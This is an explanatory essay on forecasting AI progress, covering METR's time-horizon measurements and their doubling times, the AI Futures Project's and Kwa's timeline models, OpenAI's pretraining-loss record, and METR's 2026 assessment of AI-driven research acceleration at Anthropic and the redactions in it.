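A ten-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people ten hours, and AI usually works several times faster than people do. The 50% success rate that defines the horizon is an average across tasks. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks close to its horizon of a little over two hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

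### From seconds to hours

Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives most of this series:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

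METR has had trouble measuring newer models. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, has since used Anthropic's index of model abilities to estimate a horizon of 30 to 40 hours for the best available models.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements. The new test includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models did worse at tasks that need judgment than at coding.

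The doubling time depends on the period and the tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and noted that the pace might have picked up in 2024. METR revised its tasks in January 2026, and its Time Horizon 1.1 (2026) still gave a doubling time of about seven months for the whole period, but 131 days (about four months) for models since 2023 and 89 days (about three months) for models since 2024. The old tasks had given 165 and 109 days, so part of the apparent speed-up came from changing the test. The series above shows a similar pace, with the horizon growing 18-fold in the 14 months from o1 to Opus 4.6, or doubling about every 3.4 months.

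### Dating a month-long horizon

METR counts a month of work as 167 hours. Going from 12 hours to 167 takes 3.8 doublings:

| Doubling time | Wait from February 2026 | Month-long horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 27 months | May 2028 |
| 4.3 months (131 days) | 16 months | June 2027 |
| 3.5 months | 13 months | March 2027 |
| 2.9 months (89 days) | 11 months | January 2027 |

Halving the doubling time from seven months to three and a half now moves the forecast date for a month-long horizon by a little over a year. The same change made a bigger difference in March 2025, when the best horizon was about 50 minutes and a month-long one was 7.6 doublings away. The forecast would then have been September 2029 with the longer doubling time and June 2027 with the shorter one.

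Forecasters used the slower rates. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) assumed a doubling every 170 days and expected AI to do month-long tasks with 80% reliability in about four years. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the best 50% horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. The long-run trend pointed to just under 20 hours, and she had added a little in case the recent pace was faster. A few weeks later METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was already halfway to her year-end forecast. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she called that forecast much too conservative. Her starting point of about five hours was reasonable, but the horizon grew faster than she assumed.

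### The AI Futures Project's model

To use the trend to predict when AI will reach a milestone that matters, a forecaster has to say what time horizon the milestone requires. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, tried to do this in a model it released in December 2025. The model forecasts the arrival of the Automated Coder, an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it. The forecasters choose the time horizon such an AI would need and convert it into effective compute. The model then simulates how quickly effective compute grows, including the extra growth as AI takes over more of the research.

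*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains why Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 by April 2026. He had cut the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 after seeing new measurements. He had also cut the 80% horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

We can estimate how much each change mattered with a simple extrapolation. If the 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 was a fifth of 12 hours, or 2.4 hours, then a three-year horizon was 11.3 doublings away. At 5.5 months per doubling, AI would reach that horizon in April 2031. The faster doubling time brings the date forward by 17 months, to November 2029, and the lower requirement brings it forward by another six months, to May 2029. Measurements loosely support the faster doubling time, but the lower requirement is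 a judgment about how good an AI has to be.

Kokotajlo's date is earlier than May 2029 partly because the model allows each doubling to take less time than the one before. There is a reasonable argument for this. An AI that could do anything a person can do, however long it took, would have an infinite time horizon, and a horizon that doubles at a fixed pace never becomes infinite. But nobody knows how much faster the doublings will get, or when. If the first takes four months, the wait for a one-year horizon at 80% success is:

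| Each doubling takes | Wait from February 2026 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 10% longer than the last | 61 months | March 2031 |
| As long as the last | 39 months | May 2029 |
| 10% less time than the last | 26 months | April 2028 |
| 20% less time than the last | 18 months | August 2027 |

We can't tell from the past trend which row is right, because such small changes are hard to see in noisy data. In the full model, changing the equivalent input can move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to about 2050.

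The forecasters came to share these doubts. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear what time horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite one would be enough. They added two other ways to set the requirement, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on coding uplift, or how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers.

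The simplest version of the uplift method assumes that the gain from AI, meaning uplift minus 1, doubles at a steady pace. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months, and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. On these estimates, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings and puts the Automated Coder's arrival in May 2028.

This avoids the question of an infinite horizon, but current uplift is hard to measure. METR found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, but its study probably underestimated it because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees estimated it at about 4 in a survey. With Kokotajlo's other inputs, an uplift of 1.04 gives a date in spring 2030, while an uplift of 4 gives September 2027.

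All three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging, but their overall medians still differed. Kokotajlo's was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029, and Eli Lifland's was January 2030, with a 10% chance of a date after 2070.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their dates again in November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, mainly because METR had estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would contribute so much to progress by then. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz,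 in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

### Kwa's eight parameters

Thomas Kwa, a main author of the time-horizon paper, thought the AI Futures model, which has 33 parameters, relied too heavily on time horizons. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes his alternative, which has eight parameters and doesn't use time horizons.

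Kwa forecasts f, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. It depends on effective compute, C × S, where C is computing power and S is the efficiency of the software:

f = 1 ÷ (1 + (E ÷ (C × S))^v)

E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks, and v controls how quickly further gains lead to more automation. People do only the tasks that remain, so their labor accomplishes 1 ÷ (1 − f) times as much. This factor is 2 at 50% automation and 100 at 99%. The extra labor improves S faster, which raises f again.

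The median date for 99% automation is in 2032. Kwa chose several cautious assumptions, including that AI never automates all of the research and that work on automated tasks can't substitute for work on the others. He concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or people deliberately slow it down.

But Kwa calls his inputs "basically educated guesses". He assumed that software efficiency was improving fivefold a year, although published estimates of algorithmic progress differ enormously. He also guessed that AI could do between a quarter and half of research tasks in January 2026. For v, he used a range in which going from 50% to 73% automation takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute, and going from 50% to 99% takes between 3 and 8.4 orders of magnitude more. At his starting growth rates, 2.6 times a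 year for computing power and fivefold for software efficiency, effective compute grows by 1.1 orders of magnitude a year. Without any speed-up from automation, going from 50% to 99% would then take between 2.7 and 7.5 years.

Kwa's model, like Cotra's, therefore needs an estimate of R, the computing power required. He based it on guesses about how much of today's research AI can do, rather than on brains as Cotra did. He wanted to test the model on earlier years but didn't think he could, because AI had automated very little research before 2025.

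### Noisy measurements

METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from about 5 to 66 hours. The model solved some of the hardest tasks, which left too few failures to show where its abilities end. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed the result to something like 8 or 20 hours. If the horizon doubles every 3.5 months, it would reach a month in July 2026 starting from the upper end of the interval, or in July 2027 starting from the lower end. Using the old doubling time instead of the new one would shift the date by about as much.

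Kwa replies to this kind of criticism in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (METR, 2026). He accepts that the estimate for any one model is imprecise, but argues that the trend's slope is much more reliable because the horizons span several orders of magnitude. Whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds hardly affects the trend.

This defends the long-run trend well but the recent speed-up less well, because the evidence for the speed-up comes from a few models near the top of the scale. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. Tom Cunningham, another METR researcher, pointed out that if those estimates are consistently too high or too low, METR could be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025. Timing people on longer tasks is expensive. At METR's minimum wage of $50 an hour, one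 person's attempt at a 160-hour task costs $8,000, and few good programmers can take a month off to try it.

### Tidy tasks

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that the test provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. A program has to be able to score each task, so the tasks leave little room for judgment. They don't involve working with anyone else, and few penalize mistakes. Witkin also considers the group of people METR timed too small and too unrepresentative.

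METR concedes much of this. Its researchers found that AI does worse on messier tasks and that project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written code changes that pass a standard automatic test (METR, *Notes*). Models also did poorly on the new open-ended tasks. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

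Kwa again answers that the trend matters more than the level. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, but with very different horizons. Horizons in mathematics were close to those in software, while horizons on tasks that require using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. That gap is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, so AI would reach the same horizon on those tasks 19 to 23 months later if horizons doubled every 3.5 months, and three to four years later if they doubled every seven months.

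The date of human-level AI depends on the fields where AI improves most slowly, and METR's graph covers one of the fastest. Forecasters also don't know what time horizon an AI would need to match people, whereas in chess the target was the champion's rating. The target is even harder to define for long projects, because people do most of them together. Kwa asks whether a three-year horizon would mean that an AI could do a three-year project with a manager's usual feedback or with none, but says METR has no tasks that could settle the question.

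### The 50% threshold

Few employers would accept work that fails half the time. METR also publishes 80% horizons, which have grown at about the same rate as the 50% horizons. Requiring 80% success therefore delays each date by a fixed 2.3 doublings, or 8 months at the faster pace and 16 months at the slower one.

Some work needs much higher reliability. Extending METR's curve to 99% reliability gives a horizon about 200 times shorter than the one at 50%, or under four minutes for Opus 4.6. This figure is only an illustration, because Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 varied tasks of each length, nearly all of them free of errors, and METR has 228 tasks in total. METR expects horizons at high reliability to follow a similar trend, but it has no data to confirm this.

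### Real work inside AI companies

In November 2026, the writer Ramez Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* compared the trend with figures published by OpenAI and Google on how often AI succeeds at their employees' tasks. He found that AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for unclear or impossible requests and faulty tools. The task lengths estimated from METR's test were 41 times longer than Google's figure and 33 times longer than OpenAI's.

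Part of the gap arises because METR times contractors who are new to each task. Naam notes that a specialist might be up to ten times faster. If the companies' figures reflect specialists' times, a factor of three or four remains, which messier work could plausibly explain.

Even the full gap between the two starting horizons is only about five doublings. Starting from a 16-minute horizon in October 2026, AI would reach month-long tasks at 80% success in mid-2029 if its horizon doubled every 3.5 months, and in early 2032 if it doubled every seven months. Starting from the estimate based on METR's test, the dates would be early 2028 and spring 2029.

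Naam's more serious claim is that the horizon for real work is also growing more slowly, so the gap widens each month. At OpenAI, the horizon grew much less from June to October than the trend would predict. If that continues, even 2032 could be too early. But four months at one company is a short record, and METR used six years of models to establish its trend.

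## The faster progress of 2026 and AI's share in it

Most of the forecasts so far assumed that people would supply the know-how. By 2026 AI was writing much of the leading companies' code and helping design its own successors, so how fast know-how grew had begun to depend on how good AI already was. In November OpenAI published a record of how well its models predict text, and METR reported on eleven weeks of research inside Anthropic. Both found that progress had sped up, but AI's share of the speed-up is much less clear.

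### OpenAI's loss record

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous amount of text. This stage is pretraining, and later stages teach the model to follow instructions and to reason. Pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities it gave to the n tokens that actually came next, the loss is:

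L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's code. The table adds the typical probability that each loss implies, assuming the usual natural logarithms.

| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the right token | New ability, according to Pachocki |
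|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A model from 2026 | 0.76 | 47% | Solving open mathematical problems |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% | Unknown |

Loss barely changed for almost three years after GPT-4. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 predicted text about as well as GPT-4, and that improvement began with GPT-5.3.

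In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the pretraining loss of 13 OpenAI models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), other ways of fitting the trend give a speedup of four to ten times.

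The slow rate averages two very different periods. Four years at 0.022 a year makes a total fall of 0.088, and 0.08 of that came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. That step took at most a little over a year, so the fall in 2026 was no more than about two and a half times as fast. The 2026 fall looks so steep mainly because there was almost no fall between the two.

Even so, the usual scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown. In these laws, loss falls toward a floor E, the part of the text that nobody could predict, and the distance from the floor shrinks as effective compute C grows:

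L − E is proportional to C^(−α)

Here α is a small constant, so every tenfold increase in effective compute removes the same share of the loss above the floor. OpenAI doesn't know where the real floor is, but suppose it is 0.5 and the share is a tenth. Starting from GPT-4's 0.91, the first tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.041, the second by 0.037 and the third by 0.033. If effective compute grows by a steady factor each year, loss should therefore fall a little less each year. For loss to fall seven times faster than before, the number of tenfold increases per year has to rise more than sevenfold.

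### Is the acceleration real?

The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the graph's shape may be an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible, since OpenAI admits that its test sample is small. He adds that between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens, and that the graph may not correct for this. The newer method has a larger vocabulary of longer tokens, which are harder to guess, so it could have hidden some progress in 2024. It wouldn't explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed the method again.

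The choice of test text also matters, because a model trained on more code will predict code better without necessarily improving at anything else. OpenAI warns that its code is a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3 for this reason. However, Microsoft reported a loss of 0.819 for its own model, MAI-2 Base, on the same test with the same tokens. That model also beat GPT-4 by a wide margin, and because it comes from another company, this is some evidence that the improvement is real.

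OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and "only in a smaller part to automation". It adds that AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, gives a similar explanation in more detail. OpenAI had struggled for two years to enlarge its pretraining runs. Greg Brockman, one of its founders, described a model from about March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Once its engineers had solved the problems with pretraining, they could apply everything the company had learned in the meantime and use computing power that had been waiting for it. gw doesn't claim that this is certainly right, but thinks METR should have treated it as the default explanation.

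If gw is right, extending the 2026 trend would be a mistake, because a company can't clear a two-year backlog every year. Loss would take under five months to fall from 0.76 to 0.70 at the 2026 rate, almost three years at the rate before 2026, and roughly a year and a half at the average rate since GPT-4, which is about 0.04 a year.

### From loss to abilities

Even if forecasters could predict loss perfectly, they still wouldn't know what the models will be able to do. Pachocki writes that it was not at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss, and Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky as writing that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted it. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year before a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce major results. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70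 but doesn't know what they will be.

Mowshowitz also questions whether the lower loss caused the mathematical results. Everything about the models was improving, so the two could have happened together without one causing the other.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's reply to OpenAI, Kaplan (2026) points out that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for solving problems. Kaplan compared loss with the AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many test scores into one number. The figures below appear in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the reply.

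| OpenAI model | Loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Reasoning training raised the score by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3 while loss stayed almost the same. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four but scored below both reasoning models. A forecaster who tracked only loss would have missed most of the progress of 2024 and 2025.

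Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much of the progress in open-weight models, which anyone can download, doesn't show up as lower loss. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same loss, abilities still improved about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95% interval 35 to 75%). Ivanov isn't sure that this holds for the leading companies' private models.

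The opposite mismatch also occurred in 2026, when OpenAI's loss fell steeply but, according to Techkoll, neither Epoch AI's index of abilities nor METR's showed a matching break in trend. Three METR researchers suggest, as a possible explanation, that models also differ in how well they use extra tokens when they reason, and that this ability can raise test scores while loss hardly changes.

So loss measures one part of know-how fairly precisely but leaves out another part that has recently been about as important. Also, no known level of loss corresponds to human-level AI.

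### METR's study of Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR staff worked at Anthropic to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, and METR took no payment. The staff held about 15 interviews and saw internal data on training computation, staff numbers, efficiency gains and the test scores of unreleased models.

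METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is the AECI, which has risen 1.9 times as fast for Anthropic's models since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

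METR's result depends on how the scores are analyzed and which models are included. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses of the same scores give between 1.1 and 2.9, and that including every developer's models gives 1.4. METR says its estimate could be too high because, among other reasons, the index focuses on tasks that are easy to check and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The estimate could also be too low, because some growth rates had risen again recently.

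METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the speed-up. It had expected no marked acceleration, because research usually brings diminishing returns and progress depends on adding computing power. IT之家 reports that, according to Kaplan, most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. That is less than five times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which came out three years earlier, so most of the improvement must have come from something other than larger training runs.

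### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI in research. If this is a share of the added speed, the pace would have risen by about 20% without AI's help, instead of doubling. METR calls the 80% estimate very uncertain and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

Outsiders can't easily check how much AI contributed to the faster progress. In an earlier note, METR explained that isolating AI's contribution also requires estimating what human researchers and additional computation contributed. The measurement also comes late, because progress becomes visible only after someone has built the better model.

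The employees' own estimates are much higher. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, those using the company's best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double their estimate for an earlier model a few months before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because they came from informal polls and an individual's gain isn't the same as the whole company's. Employees also told METR that AI mostly assists people and rarely does research entirely on its own.

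Nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, proposes that training models to reason, rather than AI's help, explains Anthropic's faster progress. OpenAI's progress on Epoch AI's index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it began using this technique. Anthropic's doubled in late 2025, on this view because it got the technique's full benefit a year later. Nobody credited OpenAI's speedup to AIs doing research, because AI agents were too weak in 2024. The industry as a whole has not sped up twice.

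Epoch AI found independent support for the first half of this explanation. Progress on three of its four measures of ability accelerated around the time reasoning models arrived. The exception was a test that gives models no outside tools and only five attempts to submit working code. Nostalgebraist's explanation also fits METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all developers. But it doesn't rule out METR's conclusion, because reasoning training could have started Anthropic's acceleration and help from AI could have kept it going.

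A third reading is that ability jumped once when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger kind of model, in 2026, and has grown faster since. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that the public scores also fit this pattern, with growth after the jump 1.63 times as fast as before. A jump raises ability only once, while faster growth keeps moving up the date when AI will match human abilities. Too few models have come out since Mythos for the public data to separate the two effects well.

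METR's conclusion also covers only well-specified tasks, and it has further doubts about how the acceleration applies to broader, less clearly defined ones. When Ramez Naam compared the time-horizon trend with real work, he used figures from OpenAI and Google because Anthropic had not released any as detailed as OpenAI's. Outsiders therefore can't check whether Anthropic's progress on everyday work has doubled too.

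### A simple calculation of the feedback

AI progress speeds up less than AI researchers do, because the researchers don't get more chips. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that employees who did everything four times faster would speed up AI progress only 1.75 times. If the same relationship holds at other speeds, the pace of progress rises with roughly the 0.4 power of employees' speed. The 12-fold gain that Anthropic's employees reported would then speed up progress 2.7 times. METR's figures imply that AI's help multiplied the pace by about 1.67 (2 ÷ 1.2), which would require employees to work about 3.5 times faster.

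Redwood Research thought a true fourfold gain was very unlikely at the time. Its author wrote that believing in one would cut the median estimate of the wait for an Automated Coder from four years to about 1.3 years.

In the earlier example, human-level AI is 6 orders of magnitude away, and progress is 0.2 orders of magnitude a year from hardware and 0.4 from know-how, so the wait is 10 years. If feedback from AI doubles the gain from know-how to 0.8 but leaves hardware unchanged, the wait falls to 6 years. If both gains doubled, it would fall to 5.

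AI's help could change, however, because AI becomes a better researcher as it improves, while each discovery leaves fewer easy ones to make. The table divides the gap into three parts of 2 orders of magnitude each and changes how fast know-how grows after each part.

| Speed of know-how, compared with no help from AI | First part | Second part | Third part | Total wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 3.3 years | 3.3 years | 3.3 years | 10 years |
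| Always 2 | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years | 6 years |
| 2, then 4, then 8 | 2 years | 1.1 years | 0.6 years | 3.7 years |
| 2, then 1, then 0.5 | 2 years | 3.3 years | 5 years | 10.3 years |

The last three rows are identical for the first two years, so even a forecaster who measured a doubling perfectly, as METR tried to do, couldn't tell whether the remaining wait would be under two years or more than eight.

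In a second loop, better models earn more money, which companies spend on more chips. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025. But part of that acceleration came from Anthropic becoming a larger share of the total. Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so total growth would have sped up even if neither company grew any faster than before.

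### What could limit the feedback

Research includes much more than writing code. Suppose coding takes half of a researcher's day and every experiment also needs a fixed amount of other work. Even if AI wrote all the code instantly, the researcher could at most double the number of experiments, by spending the whole day on that other work.

Anthropic reported in 2026 that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024, which is more than such a strict limit would allow. *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* (Kwa, 2026) used this figure to argue that coding agents alone had more than doubled the productivity of the company's researchers. The argument assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and other METR researchers disagree with its conclusion. A reader of Kwa's note suggested that making code easier to produce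 may let people test many more ideas without finding good ones any more often.

Choosing what to work on may be the hardest part to automate. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in its judgment about which goals to pursue. If those gaps persist, the pace of progress will depend on people's judgment, however fast the experiments go. METR found no sign that algorithms, data or computation for training and experiments would hold Anthropic back significantly over the next 12 months. But METR's view of these limits changed several times during the study, and it isn't confident in the finding.

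Companies could also choose to slow down. Pachocki proposed that they agree on a limit for loss that nobody crosses until people can monitor the models better. Ivanov calculates that such a limit would at most halve the pace of progress if private models behave like the public ones, since developers could keep improving everything that loss doesn't measure. Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX's AI division supported him. But according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic said in the filing for its stock market listing that Amodei's call doesn't describe the company's own development or release schedule.

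### What outside forecasters can't see

Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Mowshowitz notes that the full version was about 100 pages long and that the removed parts include METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR says much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the public has to trust METR's judgment far more than METR thinks ideal.

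Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, and that the information was commercially sensitive. His argument is reasonable, and it applies to any know-how valuable enough to change a forecast, so companies have the most reason to hide the discoveries that most affect when human-level AI arrives.

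Outsiders also get the information late. METR's graph included three unreleased models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz writes that with only the public models, one could still argue that Mythos was a single jump and the pace hadn't otherwise changed. Anthropic had published an estimated acceleration of about 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and adding the newest internal models raised the estimate to 1.9.

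Published figures can omit information. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version described the gain in research speed as significant but less than twofold, while the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

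OpenAI has made some of this easier to see by publishing its loss. Microsoft followed with its own figure, and on December 4 Anthropic released its loss curve. METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. The companies measured loss on different text, so forecasters can compare each company's loss with its own past results but can't compare Anthropic's with OpenAI's. To choose among the last three rows of the table above, forecasters would need to know which limits Anthropic's researchers expect to meet next, and that analysis is still secret.
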